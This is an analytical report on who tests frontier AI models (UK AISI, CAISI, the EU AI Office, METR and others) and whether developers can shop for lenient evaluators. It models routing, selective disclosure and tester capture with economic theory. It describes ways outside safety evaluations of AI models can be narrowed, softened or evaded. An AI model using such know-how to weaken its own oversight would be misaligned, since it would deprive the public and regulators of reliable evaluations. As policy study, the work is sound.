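# Multiple government AI testers and whether developers can shop among them

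## Who tests frontier AI models, and what shopping among testers would mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These developers test their own models before release, for example to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Since 2023, government institutes and private evaluators have run such tests too. In most cases, the developer decides which of these outside testers get access to a model, when, and on what terms. A growing number of testers might free each of them from relying on any one developer, but it might also let developers choose whichever tester is most lenient.

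### The testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is one of the largest and best-funded government testers. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside what is now its science and technology department. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. It tests models before and after release, mainly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, for the ability to act without human oversight, and for the strength of their safeguards. It gives its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back, as the leader of one testing team explains in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Unlike a regulator, the institute does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points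 out. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation would change that.

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. This report calls it CAISI because most of its agreements and test reports date from before the last change. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, and tests models for national security risks. By May 2026 it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had voluntary agreements with five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government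 now has pre-release access to AI models*. Its position has since weakened. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, describes an office that has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research. CAISI cannot compel access either. The White House's framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, and its text was still secret in September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

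The European AI Office, a publicly funded part of the European Commission, differs from the other testers because its work is backed by law. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and to fine a company that refuses. These powers cover models on the European market and do not include a standing right to test every model before release.

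Japan, Singapore and South Korea have smaller institutes that are also publicly funded. Japan's is part of a government technology agency, Singapore's is at a university and South Korea's is part of a state research institute. They write testing guides, develop methods and run evaluations, but none is a regulator that can order a foreign developer to hand over a model. All three belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government testers.

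The best-known private evaluators differ in who pays them. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. It is funded by donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Apollo Research, which started in London, tests models for deception and hidden goals and works with developers under contract. Irregular, a venture-backed security company, tests models' hacking ability and has developers among its customers. The Associated Press noted that developers can limit these evaluators' access and choose not to use their evaluations.

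### What a tester needs from a developer

Dependence is how much a tester loses if a developer withdraws access, money, computing credits or cooperation. A tester may depend on a developer for some of these but not others.

Access to the model matters most, and testers can have more or less of it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which staff wrote after about a year of testing, lists what they need for a good evaluation. They want both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. They also want to switch the safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on a chosen kind of task. If the public version declines a question about anthrax, the tester still doesn't know whether the model has the answer, which a determined attacker might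 later extract. Without the helpful-only version, a tester has to break the safeguards before it can measure what the model is capable of.

Testers also need the developer's cooperation. The same document calls for regular talks with the developer's technical staff, who know how to get the best performance out of the model, and for access to the developer's internal results to calibrate against. It also calls for a promise not to log the tester's questions, since the developer could use the logs to learn what the test contains.

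Public funding does not guarantee a tester access to models. UK AISI has priority access to state supercomputers, but a developer that keeps its model on its own servers also controls how many questions a tester may put to it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that testers often share a single access point with a cap on use, and that some now get days where they once had weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." Even a well-funded institute can lose access. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of that model. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, later said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about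 the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Money and computing credits influence private evaluators more than government testers, since private evaluators must pay for tests that grow more expensive with each generation of models. Government testers can also be influenced this way, because they buy or borrow tools. For example, CAISI developed a chemistry test with Scale AI, which also sells data to AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the project.

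Staff are the least visible channel through which developers could influence testers. Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for a developer or could do so next. UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its scientific leaders have run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That experience is a reason to hire them, but it is also one of the common routes to capture, in which a tester comes to serve the interests of the developers it tests instead of the public. A career history alone is not evidence that this has happened.

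### Shopping and what resembles it

A developer shops when it chooses a tester, or chooses which tester's result to show, because it expects or knows that the result will be favourable. In routing, the developer picks the most lenient tester before anyone has run a test. In selective disclosure, it tries several testers and shows only the favourable results. A tester engages in catering when it loosens its standards to attract or keep developers.

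Developers often have legitimate reasons for choosing a particular tester. A developer may want the evaluator that knows most about deception, or one whose staff have security clearance for questions about weapons. It may need an answer quickly, or prefer its own government to a foreign one when a model could have military uses. One way to distinguish these reasons from shopping is to ask whether the developer would have picked the same tester if it had expected every tester to reach the same finding. Outsiders can rarely answer that with confidence, and three hypothetical cases show why.

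Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. One evaluator asks for a month and a helpful-only version of the model. Another offers to finish in eight days using the ordinary public interface, and the developer accepts. This was a choice for speed if the developer was trying to meet its release date, but it was routing if managers had read the slower evaluator's earlier reports and wanted no more like them. The contract and the dates would look the same in both cases. The motive matters a good deal for blame, but much less for what the public learns about the model, because the test is equally limited either way.

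Suppose a developer hires three evaluators under confidentiality agreements. Two find that the model gives a beginner serious help in breaking into networks. The third, using a different set of tasks, finds nothing alarming, and the developer publishes only that report. This selective disclosure can happen even if all three evaluators are equally strict and honest, because tests of AI models are noisy enough for results to differ by luck.

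In the last case, an evaluator earns half its income from one developer. Shortly before the contract comes up for renewal, the evaluator's managers cut two worrying paragraphs from a report. The developer did not ask for the cut and has never approached another evaluator. This is catering without shopping, and it can happen because the fear of losing a customer can affect an evaluator as much as actually losing one. Anyone who looked only for developers switching testers would miss it.

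### What a lenient test looks like

Most AI testers don't issue a pass or fail, so they can't be lenient in the way a garage is when it passes a car that should have failed. UK AISI's staff wrote that the science was too young for independent evaluations to serve as certification, in the sense of a confident assurance that a system is safe. A developer can instead hope for a clean result, meaning a report that gives no reason to delay, restrict or change a release. An accommodating tester can make a clean result more likely without reporting anything false.

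A developer can narrow the scope of a test. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance varies greatly from one area of cyber security to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how it performs in the others. If a tester examines only the areas where the model is weak, its report will be accurate but won't cover areas where the model may be stronger.

A tester can accept less time. UK AISI planned its testing in three tiers. The light tier consists of automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Staff warned that this tier gives low accuracy and little confidence that the model has shown its full ability. The standard tier adds hand-tuned prompts, new attacks on the safeguards and some work by outside experts, and takes another week or two. The elevated tier can take several weeks and can include studies that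 compare people working with and without the model. A developer that allows only one week in effect limits the tester to the light tier.

A tester can also settle for weaker access, such as the public version only, or for a small computing budget. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model's cyber capabilities (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Finally, the tester can agree to soften the report's wording, delay publication until after the model's release, or publish nothing.

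All of these are hard to interpret from outside, because a strict tester with poor access produces much the same document as a lenient one. Chan said in Axios that short testing windows and limited access both result from the system being voluntary. If he is right, developers impose much of what looks like accommodation, and testers put up with it. That would still suggest that testers depend on developers, but it would not prove that they cater to them.

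### Two claims about having more testers

The worry that evaluators might lower their standards to compete for business predates most of the institutes. In an early online forum discussion, when ARC Evals (the team that became METR) had few rivals, one participant imagined a rule requiring developers to get a certificate from a government-approved evaluator before training or releasing a powerful model. Evaluators would then compete for a few large clients, and the lenient ones might win most of the business. The participant also described a better case, in which companies want outsiders to find their faults because a public failure would hurt the share price. Even then, evaluators might compete to find the faults that are easiest to detect and miss the rare, catastrophic ones.

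The replies did not settle the question. One participant found the danger plausible, and had elsewhere put the chance that looser standards would crowd out stricter ones at roughly 10%, but noticed that most people in the field seemed confident it would not happen. The reasons suggested for that confidence were that developers cared about the risk, that evaluators and developers were on good terms, and that few groups did this work. The last reason no longer holds, and good terms with the developer look less reassuring if they are seen as a form of dependence. Another participant argued that having a single evaluator was neither attainable nor desirable, since rival teams develop better methods, and that the task was instead to design incentives so that competition rewards rigour. Someone proposed sending evaluators a mixture of real models and models with planted faults, without telling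 them which were which, and making them pay for any faults they missed. The same person acknowledged that building faulty models is expensive and could be dangerous, and that no payout would cover a catastrophe.

The hopeful claim about today's testers is that having several of them makes it harder for a developer to escape outside testing. A developer that dislikes the findings of a sole tester can end outside testing by denying it access, but if there are ten testers, excluding one attracts notice and leaves nine others that may find the same fault. Testers can also share tools, so a new one need not ask developers for help building its own. Several institutes and evaluators already use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software.

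The opposing claim is that each additional tester gives developers another place to take a model, and that a tester that is easy to replace has more to lose by being strict. There are few frontier developers, and the supply of testing is growing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits as a reason for UK AISI to look beyond pre-release testing. In November 2026, the British government offered the institute's evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*).

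Much of the disagreement is about whether another tester's report replaces the existing ones or adds to them. Adding testers increases scrutiny if governments and customers want to see every report, but gives the developer more choice if they will accept any one.

### The four conditions for shopping

Shopping can work only if the developer can choose its tester, the testers differ in strictness, the developer can avoid or hide unfavourable results, and one favourable result satisfies the audience.

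Of the conditions for shopping, AI testing most clearly meets the one that developers can choose their testers, since nearly all testers' access to models is voluntary. Developers can therefore also skip outside testing entirely, which is a different problem from shopping and perhaps a worse one. They have less choice when a tester has something no other can offer, such as clearance to work with classified information.

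Differences in strictness matter mainly for routing, because a developer has to predict which testers will be lenient. Developers are well placed to do this because they receive the reports on their own models, including reports that are never published, and so know each tester's habits better than the public can. Selective disclosure requires only that results differ, for whatever reason.

Whether a developer can hide unfavorable results depends on who owns the report and who may publish it. A duty to publish every completed evaluation would end selective disclosure. It would not prevent routing, because a strict tester that never runs the test has no report to publish.

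The audience is the hardest of the four to define. Where a law requires a certificate, one is enough to enter the market, and nobody needs to ask about other testers. Frontier AI mostly has no such certificate, so the audience is a loose collection of customers, investors, journalists and officials who may read in a developer's release documents that outside experts examined the model. Shopping helps a developer when these readers insist on an outside test but do not mind who does it. If they do not care about outside tests, the developer can skip testing altogether. If they ask which testers saw the model, with what access, and what other testers found, the developer gains little by shopping.

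## Theory: whether more testers make each one less dependent

A tester becomes less dependent on a developer when it can get what the developer supplies from someone else. This follows from the theory of power in sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). By his definition, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants what B controls and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. An alternative that takes a lot of money or effort to use reduces dependence only a little. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B, and usually each has some power over the other.

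Power in this sense belongs to a relationship, not an organisation. UK AISI's influence over a developer therefore depends not only on its budget but also on how much the developer wants its tests and whether anyone else could run them.

### Whose alternatives a new tester adds to

Emerson illustrated this with two children who have only each other to play with. They take turns because each needs the other. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with two playmates now needs each of them less, while the old friend wants company as much as before and still has no one else to play with. Emerson expected the child with two playmates to slowly dominate the old friend, though none of the three might understand why.

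A new testing institute gives the developer another place to take its model, but it doesn't give the existing testers a second source of that model, because only the developer can supply it before release. A rival developer's model is a poor substitute when a government wants to know what this one can do. Sharing tools with the new institute does not make the existing testers any less dependent on the developer for access.

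Emerson listed four ways in which such an imbalance can shrink, and each has a counterpart in testing:

- The weaker party can want less of what the stronger one controls. An institute could move staff to research that needs no unreleased models.
- It can find another source. Testers could pass results to one another, so that a tester without access still learns what the others found.
- It can make the stronger party value the relationship more. A tester could become so good at finding faults, or so well respected, that developers would be sorry to lose it.
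- It can unite with others to deny the stronger party its alternatives. Testers could agree that none of them will accept less than a certain amount of time or access.

A weaker party can also adjust its own values until giving in no longer hurts. Emerson called this cost reduction, and warned that the imbalance remains and the weaker party is still exposed to the next demand. A tester that has worked for years with one-week testing windows might come to regard a week as enough.

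### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured these losses, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose there is only one tester. If it refuses the developer's terms, the developer loses its only outside check, which is worth 10 to it. If the developer shuts the tester out, the tester learns nothing about the model and also loses 10. Now suppose a second tester becomes available as an imperfect substitute. The developer would then lose only 2 if the first tester refused.

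| Arrangement | Developer's loss if a tester refuses its terms | Tester's loss if the developer shuts it out |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 10 | 10 |
| Two testers working separately | 2 | 10 |
| Two testers that share results | 2 | 3 |
| Two testers that refuse together | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the first tester asks for two more weeks, and the developer would lose 5 from the delay. A developer with only one tester would agree, because it would lose 10 without that tester. Once it has a substitute, it would refuse, because it would lose only 2 if the first tester left. The tester has 10 at stake, so it will probably drop the request.

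If the two testers share results, the first one loses only 3 by being excluded, since it still receives the other's findings. It can now refuse terms it considers worse than that loss. It still can't get the two weeks, because the developer still loses only 2 by excluding it. Sharing results thus makes it easier for a tester to refuse terms but does little to help it get better ones.

Joint refusal does strengthen the testers. If both insist on the extra weeks, the developer again faces a loss of 10 and has reason to wait. But neither tester can then fall back on the other's results, because when both refuse there are none to share. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), two economists who studied what happens when several parties try to influence the same agent, noted that such parties could often gain by cooperating. They thought cooperation unlikely in many cases, however, and cited the notoriously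 poor coordination between American state and federal agencies.

A second tester may not reduce the first one's leverage much. The developer's loss if the first tester refuses stays close to 10 if that tester has security clearances that the second lacks, or if customers and officials want to see both reports. The loss may also have been small when there was only one tester. If it was 1, the second tester has almost no leverage to remove. Leicht observed in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the period of OpenAI's o1 model, that no jurisdiction then required a model to pass particular tests before release, and that releases went ahead despite worrying results.

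### What the public stands to lose

A tester's dependence on a developer is different from the public's dependence on that tester. The public depends on a tester to the extent that people and governments would know less about a model if the developer excluded that tester. When there are several testers, excluding one doesn't necessarily leave every government uninformed. For instance, when Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, what Britain could still learn about the model depended on whether another tester had it and was free to share its findings.

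A new tester can therefore weaken the existing ones and still leave the public better informed. Suppose a sole tester has a 60% chance of finding a serious fault. With two testers of the same quality whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. Now suppose fear of losing access makes both more lenient, so that each has only a 40% chance. The chance that at least one finds the fault is then 64%, still slightly higher than the sole tester's 60%. The public is worse informed only if each tester's chance falls below about 37%.

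This calculation makes some assumptions that favor having multiple testers. It assumes that both testers examine the model, but if a developer uses only one of the softened testers, the chance is just 40%. It also assumes that the testers miss different things, which is less likely if they use the same software and questions. Finally, it assumes that somebody sees both reports and takes the worse one seriously.

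The economist Jean-Jacques Laffont, in *Multiregulation and Development* (2000), used a model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz to show how much depends on how two judgements are combined. Two fallible examiners review a project. Under one rule the project goes ahead only if both approve it, and under the other it goes ahead if either does. If each examiner wrongly approves 20% of bad projects and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, and their errors are independent, then requiring both approvals lets 4% of bad projects through and blocks 36% of good ones. Requiring only one approval lets 36% of bad projects through and blocks 4% of good ones.

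When the two error rates are equal, as they are here, the choice between the rules comes down to a simple comparison. Let *g* be the share of projects that are good, *W* the value of a good one and *V* the harm from a bad one. Requiring both approvals is better if

(1 − *g*) × *V* > *g* × *W*

that is, if the harm from approving every bad project would exceed the benefit from approving every good one. Laffont concluded that questions which can threaten society, such as public health or security, favour requiring both. An audience that is content with any one clean result has in effect adopted the "either" rule, under which a second tester raises the chance that a dangerous model gets a clean result from someone.

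### How separate regulators can restrain each other

The best theoretical case for having several testers is that a developer could gain less by winning over any one of them. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that even when no regulator is public-spirited, a government can limit capture by splitting the job of monitoring a firm among several of them, because each then has less to offer the firm.

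The steps are easiest to follow in a related model that Laffont wrote with Mathieu Meleu. A government buys a service from a firm, and only the firm knows its own costs. A low-cost firm wants to pass for a high-cost one and keep the difference. Regulators look for evidence of the firm's true costs and can hide what they find, but they cannot invent evidence. The firm would pay a regulator to hide the evidence, so the government must make the reward for reporting it at least as attractive as the bribe.

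Suppose that hiding the truth is worth 100 to a low-cost firm, and that two independent sources of evidence each expose the firm half the time. A single regulator with both sources will have evidence in three cases out of four. In those cases its silence fully protects the firm, so the firm would pay up to 100 for that silence. To keep the regulator honest, the government must pay it 100 each time it has evidence, or 75 on average.

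If each source instead goes to a different regulator, a regulator that finds evidence must decide whether to sell its silence before it knows what the other has found. Half the time the other will also have evidence and will report it, so the firm will have nothing left to protect and will pay no bribe. Silence is therefore worth only 50 on average. Each regulator finds evidence half the time, so the government expects to pay 25 to each, or 50 in all. It saves 25 because an honest report by one regulator makes the other's silence worthless.

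In AI testing, the bribe would more likely be continued access or a renewed contract than money. A tester that has found a fault could keep quiet about it to stay on good terms with the developer. If another tester is examining the same model for the same fault, the developer gains less from that silence and has less reason to reward it. The first tester is just as dependent as before, and would still lose 10 if the developer shut it out, but the developer can get less out of that dependence.

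This restraint works only where the testers' findings overlap, because in the model the benefit comes entirely from cases in which both regulators hold evidence. If one institute tests only for biological risks and another only for hacking, the public gets a broader picture, but each institute is the sole holder of what it finds and can trade it away as freely as a lone tester could.

The timing of communication also matters. Laffont pointed out that if regulators can coordinate their offers to the firm after learning what each has found, keeping them honest costs as much as with a single regulator. This complicates the case for sharing results. A tester that knows the other testers found nothing also knows that its own silence would keep the fault hidden. Testers could avoid this problem by sharing results only after each has filed a report that it cannot change. Laffont also warned against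 having regulators supervise one another, because that makes it easy for them to exchange favours.

Laffont and Martimort proved their 1999 result only for the case in which regulators ask for bribes that the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. A regulator that sees only part of the firm's affairs may well ask for little, since it can't be sure how much its silence is worth to the firm. The proof does not cover regulators that ask for more and risk being refused.

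Officials can also check testers by comparing their reports. If one tester reports nothing alarming and another finds a serious fault in the same model, officials can ask the first why it missed the fault, and a tester that expects the question has a reason to be thorough. Economists call this yardstick competition. Laffont thought that differences nobody can observe weaken it considerably. Unless AI testers' reports state how much access and time each tester had, officials may penalize a tester that had poor access and overlook a lenient one. The same person must also see both reports, which a developer that discloses selectively will prevent.

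### Why each may leave the work to the other

All of this assumes that two testers will both do the work. Earlier theorists of duplicate agencies often assumed the same, taking each agency's behavior as given. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models that behavior as a choice. A political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task, and each agency picks its policy or level of effort based on its own policy preferences. Duplication can help the leader when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency has similar aims, so a government with one trustworthy institute gains less from a second. Several agencies can also do worse than one, because each may rely on the others' effort.

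Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, found the same problem among overseers. In his model, two legislative committees watch one agency. Either can pay for an audit, and both see the result. Each committee weighs the cost against only its own benefit, so the two sometimes carry out fewer audits than would be best for them jointly. Both committees want the agency to do well, so oversight can weaken even without disagreement between overseers.

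In the worked example, a test is worth 10 to a tester with no other source of information. If the other tester is already testing and shares its results, a second test adds only 3. At a cost of 4 per test, each tester would run one if the other did not, but neither would run a second. Yet the second test would be worth 3 to each of them, or 6 in total, which is more than it costs. At a cost of 12, neither would run even the first test, although it would be worth 20 to the two together.

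With result sharing, an excluded tester therefore loses 3 instead of 10, but for the same reason each tester has less motive to test. In Gailmard's model, better audits can weaken that motive further, because a good first audit leaves less for a second to discover. Benefits that go only to the auditor strengthen it. For an AI institute, these might include public credit, experience for its staff, and answers to questions about its own country's secrets that it would not ask a foreign tester to investigate.

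Duplication also divides a small pool of experts among more institutions. Laffont advised poor countries with few skilled regulators to begin with fairly centralised regulation, and suggested that several countries could share a regional regulator. Frontier AI testing has a similar staff shortage in rich countries, and ten institutes with a handful of experts each might find fewer problems than three well-staffed ones.

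Overlap may still be worthwhile for political reasons. Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, argued that although giving several agencies of different capacity the same task looks wasteful, it can help voters hold politicians to account. This benefit applies more readily to two testers in one country than to the British and American institutes, which answer to different voters.

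### Institutes that cannot compel access

Laffont and Martimort's argument relies on a government that decides which regulators exist and what each one inspects. The firm cannot turn an inspector away. Frontier developers, however, can drop UK AISI or CAISI after an unwelcome report. They can also give testers different versions of a model, or ask them to examine different risks, so that their findings never overlap. Testers can then restrain each other, as regulators do in the theory, only as far as the developer allows.

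The models also use rewards that AI testing lacks. In the models, the government pays regulators for the evidence they report. An AI institute's budget does not normally rise with each fault it finds, and a private evaluator whose customers are developers may lose business by finding one. Reputation could partly replace these payments if the public eventually learns which testers found the faults.

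Two other assumptions fit better. Testers can hide evidence more easily than they can invent it, since another team with the same version of the model can rerun a recorded attack to see whether it works. It also seems fair to assume that testers do not conspire to sell their silence. But testers that all fear the same developer could soften their reports without ever discussing it, and each one's silence would then help the developer as much as if they had conspired. Laffont considered the case where both regulators hide evidence because each expects the other to, and showed that the government could prevent it by setting the rewards properly, but voluntary testing has no rewards to set.

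The assumptions behind Ting's and Gailmard's warnings are easier to meet. Tests are expensive, staff are scarce, and institutes can use each other's shared results at little cost. CAISI has a much smaller budget than its British counterpart, so it would have an obvious reason to rely on British tests. Gailmard's committees can always audit if they are willing to pay, but an institute also needs the developer's permission. When only one institute tests a model, outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the others chose to rely on its results or never got access.

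The European AI Office comes closest to the regulators in Laffont and Martimort's model, because the law allows the Commission to demand access to an AI model. But it is only one body. A second tester could limit what the office could trade away only if it examined the same AI model for the same faults, and a tester without the EU's powers would usually need the developer's consent to do that.

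## Theory: what happens when the developer chooses the tester

Suppose three testers examine the same dangerous AI model. Each detects the danger 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three detect it in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases. In the other 48.8%, at least one tester misses it, so a developer that shows only its best result can present a clean one. If the public instead insists on three clean results, the model passes only if all three testers miss the danger, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases.

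Insisting on three clean results makes false alarms more likely. If each tester has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, the chance that at least one does is 27.1%. The public could instead go by the majority, which produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single tester, but only if it sees all three reports.

| What the public goes by | Dangerous model passes | Safe model flagged |
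|---|---|---|
| One tester | 20% | 10% |
| Best of three results | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| At least two clean results out of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three clean results out of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

These percentages are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any honest testers that sometimes make mistakes. With ten testers, the number in the International Network, a developer that showed only its best result would have a clean result to show for 89.3% of dangerous models.

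The strength of a clean result as evidence of safety therefore depends on how the developer obtained it. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. After a clean result from a single tester, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 2.4%. If the developer used three testers and reported only the best result, the chance is 5.1%, so a reader who mistakes that result for a single test underestimates the danger by about half. If all three testers return clean results, the chance is roughly 0.1%.

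### Shared errors and unequal testers

The calculation changes if the testers make the same mistakes. If their errors coincide completely, either all three miss the danger or none does. A dangerous model then passes 20% of the time and a safe one triggers an alarm 10% of the time, whichever rule the public uses. Having several testers therefore helps neither the developer nor the public.

Real testers, some of which share software and questions, probably fall in between. Suppose their errors coincide for half of all models and are unrelated for the rest. Then 34.4% of dangerous models get a clean result from at least one of three testers, and 10.4% get one from all three. The developer gains less from selective disclosure than if all errors were unrelated, but the strict rule lets through 13 times as many dangerous models.

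Suppose three testers differ in strictness and detect a dangerous model 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. A developer that knows this can use routing, sending its model only to the weakest tester. A dangerous model would then get a clean result 50% of the time, compared with 10% from the strictest tester.

| What happens | Unrelated errors | Nested errors |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses only the weakest tester | 50% | 50% |
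| The developer tries all three and shows the best result | 64% | 50% |
| The public requires three clean results | 1% | 10% |

The figures are the share of dangerous models that pass. With nested errors, a stricter tester catches everything a weaker one catches, and more. Nesting removes the benefit of trying several testers in the hope of a lucky pass, but it doesn't stop routing, because a developer can still choose the weakest tester, which misses half of the dangerous models.

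Adding the weakest tester can help or harm. If the testers' errors are unrelated and a model must pass every tester, the two stronger testers let through 2% of dangerous models, and adding the weakest lowers that to 1%. But if the developer shows only its best result, adding the weakest raises the share of dangerous models that pass from 28% to 64%.

### Honest raters and inflated ratings

Most formal work on how people choose their examiners is about credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a bond or other security is to default. The company selling the security, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating. In these models, the issuer corresponds to the developer, the rating agency to the tester, and investors to the public.

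Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) asked why shopping for ratings might have had little effect for decades and then begun to inflate ratings before the financial crisis. Their answer was that securities had become more complex. In their model, each agency issues an honest forecast that is right on average, but the issuer can choose which one to publish. When a security is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by choosing among them. When it is complex, their forecasts differ more, and the most favourable one is further above the truth.

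Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 50, and three honest testers each give it a score that typically errs by 2 points in either direction. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the published score will average about 52, even though no tester has changed its standards. If the typical error is 10 points, it will average between 58 and 59. These figures assume that the testers' errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve.

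The prediction of inflated ratings depends on investors not correcting for the issuer's choice. If they know that a rating is the best of three and how noisy ratings are, they can subtract the expected exaggeration, but they still cannot tell a deserved high rating from a lucky one. For AI, the theory implies that selective disclosure should benefit developers most for new and poorly understood capabilities, where methods are least settled and honest testers are most likely to disagree.

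### Why two testers can be worse than one

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which rating agencies can lie and some investors are more trusting than others. An issuer has an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency receives an informative but sometimes wrong signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay to have it published. Trusting investors take published ratings at face value and keep their original opinion if they see none. Sophisticated investors understand everyone's incentives and treat a missing rating as a bad one.

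An agency earns its fee only if the issuer likes the rating, so it may be tempted to call a bad investment good. If the investment then fails, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency in future. The agency therefore inflates its rating when the fee exceeds the expected loss of future business. This catering becomes more tempting when more investors are trusting or investments fail less often. Bolton and colleagues expected both conditions in a boom.

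Their more surprising result is that trusting investors can be misled even when all the agencies are honest. Suppose each signal is right 80% of the time. A lone agency proposes a bad rating in half of all cases. With two agencies, both ratings are good in 34% of cases, both are bad in 34%, and they disagree in 32%. When they disagree, the two signals cancel out, and the investment is again as likely to be bad as good. But the issuer publishes only the good rating, so trusting investors never see the bad one and conclude that the investment is 80% likely to be good. They buy too much, while sophisticated investors find the price too high and stay away.

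Because of this, one honest agency produces a larger total benefit in the model than two honest agencies, even though two have more information. The result holds only if there are enough trusting investors to make shopping profitable, and the model leaves out other benefits of a second agency, such as better methods. Two honest agencies still do better than a single agency that inflates its ratings, so competition could help if it made agencies more honest.

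Theorists disagree on whether competition between rating agencies inflates ratings. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, a lone agency can charge more for a false good rating, but it also has more future business to lose if investors catch it. When they added a second period to the model, so that the value of a reputation came from later profits, the two effects cancelled out, and a lone agency inflated its ratings under the same conditions as two competing ones. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, also weighed fees against reputation but found that competing agencies inflate more than a monopolist. Wang and Xu (2015) likewise found that ratings get worse as more agencies compete for an issuer's fees. They also found that agencies report truthfully if a third party pays them.

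A third party, the public, already funds government institutes. That would remove their incentive to cater to developers only if the institutes' access to models did not depend on their findings.

Bolton and colleagues also considered remedies. If the issuer must pay before it sees the rating, the agency has no financial reason to inflate it, but the issuer can still hide a bad one. Automatically publishing every completed rating prevents this. Under these two rules, though, the agency is paid whatever it finds and may not work carefully, so someone has to check its methods. Requiring issuers to obtain and publish ratings from both agencies would also end shopping in the model, and would give investors all the available information.

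### When silence is bad news

According to an old argument in economics, none of this should fool a rational audience. Suppose everyone knows that a tester has given a model a grade from A to D, and that the developer can choose whether to publish it. A developer with an A publishes it. Readers then know that a silent developer has a B or worse, so a developer with a B publishes to avoid being taken for a C or D. A developer with a C publishes for the same reason, and only developers with a D have nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leads readers to treat silence as a D.

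The argument fails if the audience isn't sure that a result exists. In the earlier example, one model in ten is dangerous, and a tester catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Developers publish clean results and keep quiet about alarms. If everyone knows that the tester examined a certain model, silence about it means an alarm, and the chance that the model is dangerous is 47%. But if only one model in five goes to an outside tester, and the audience doesn't know which, most silent developers had no test. The chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous is then 11.5%, barely above the 10% rate for all models. Silence becomes stronger evidence of danger as outside testing becomes more common, and if nine models in ten went to a tester, the chance would be 32%.

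Unravelling also fails if developers have reasons other than a bad result to withhold a report. A report on how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help real attackers, so a developer with nothing to hide may still have good reason not to publish it. The developer could publish the conclusion without the details, but if readers accept secrecy as normal, developers with bad results can give the same reason for withholding theirs. And unravelling only works on readers who ask what is missing.

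### When nobody can count the attempts

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, showed that shopping can persist even when every rating agency is honest and every investor is rational. In their model, this depends on whether investors can see that an issuer has contacted an agency.

An issuer has a project that may be good or bad, and at first it knows no more about it than investors do. On average such projects aren't worth funding, so the issuer needs a good rating to raise money. It can buy a rating from one of two agencies, look at it, decide whether to try the other, and then choose what to publish. The theorists assumed that one rating is worth its cost to society but a second is not.

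If investors can see an issuer's contacts with agencies, unravelling works. Investors treat any unpublished rating as a low one, so the issuer gains nothing by hiding it. The issuer buys one rating, then publishes it and goes ahead only if it is high.

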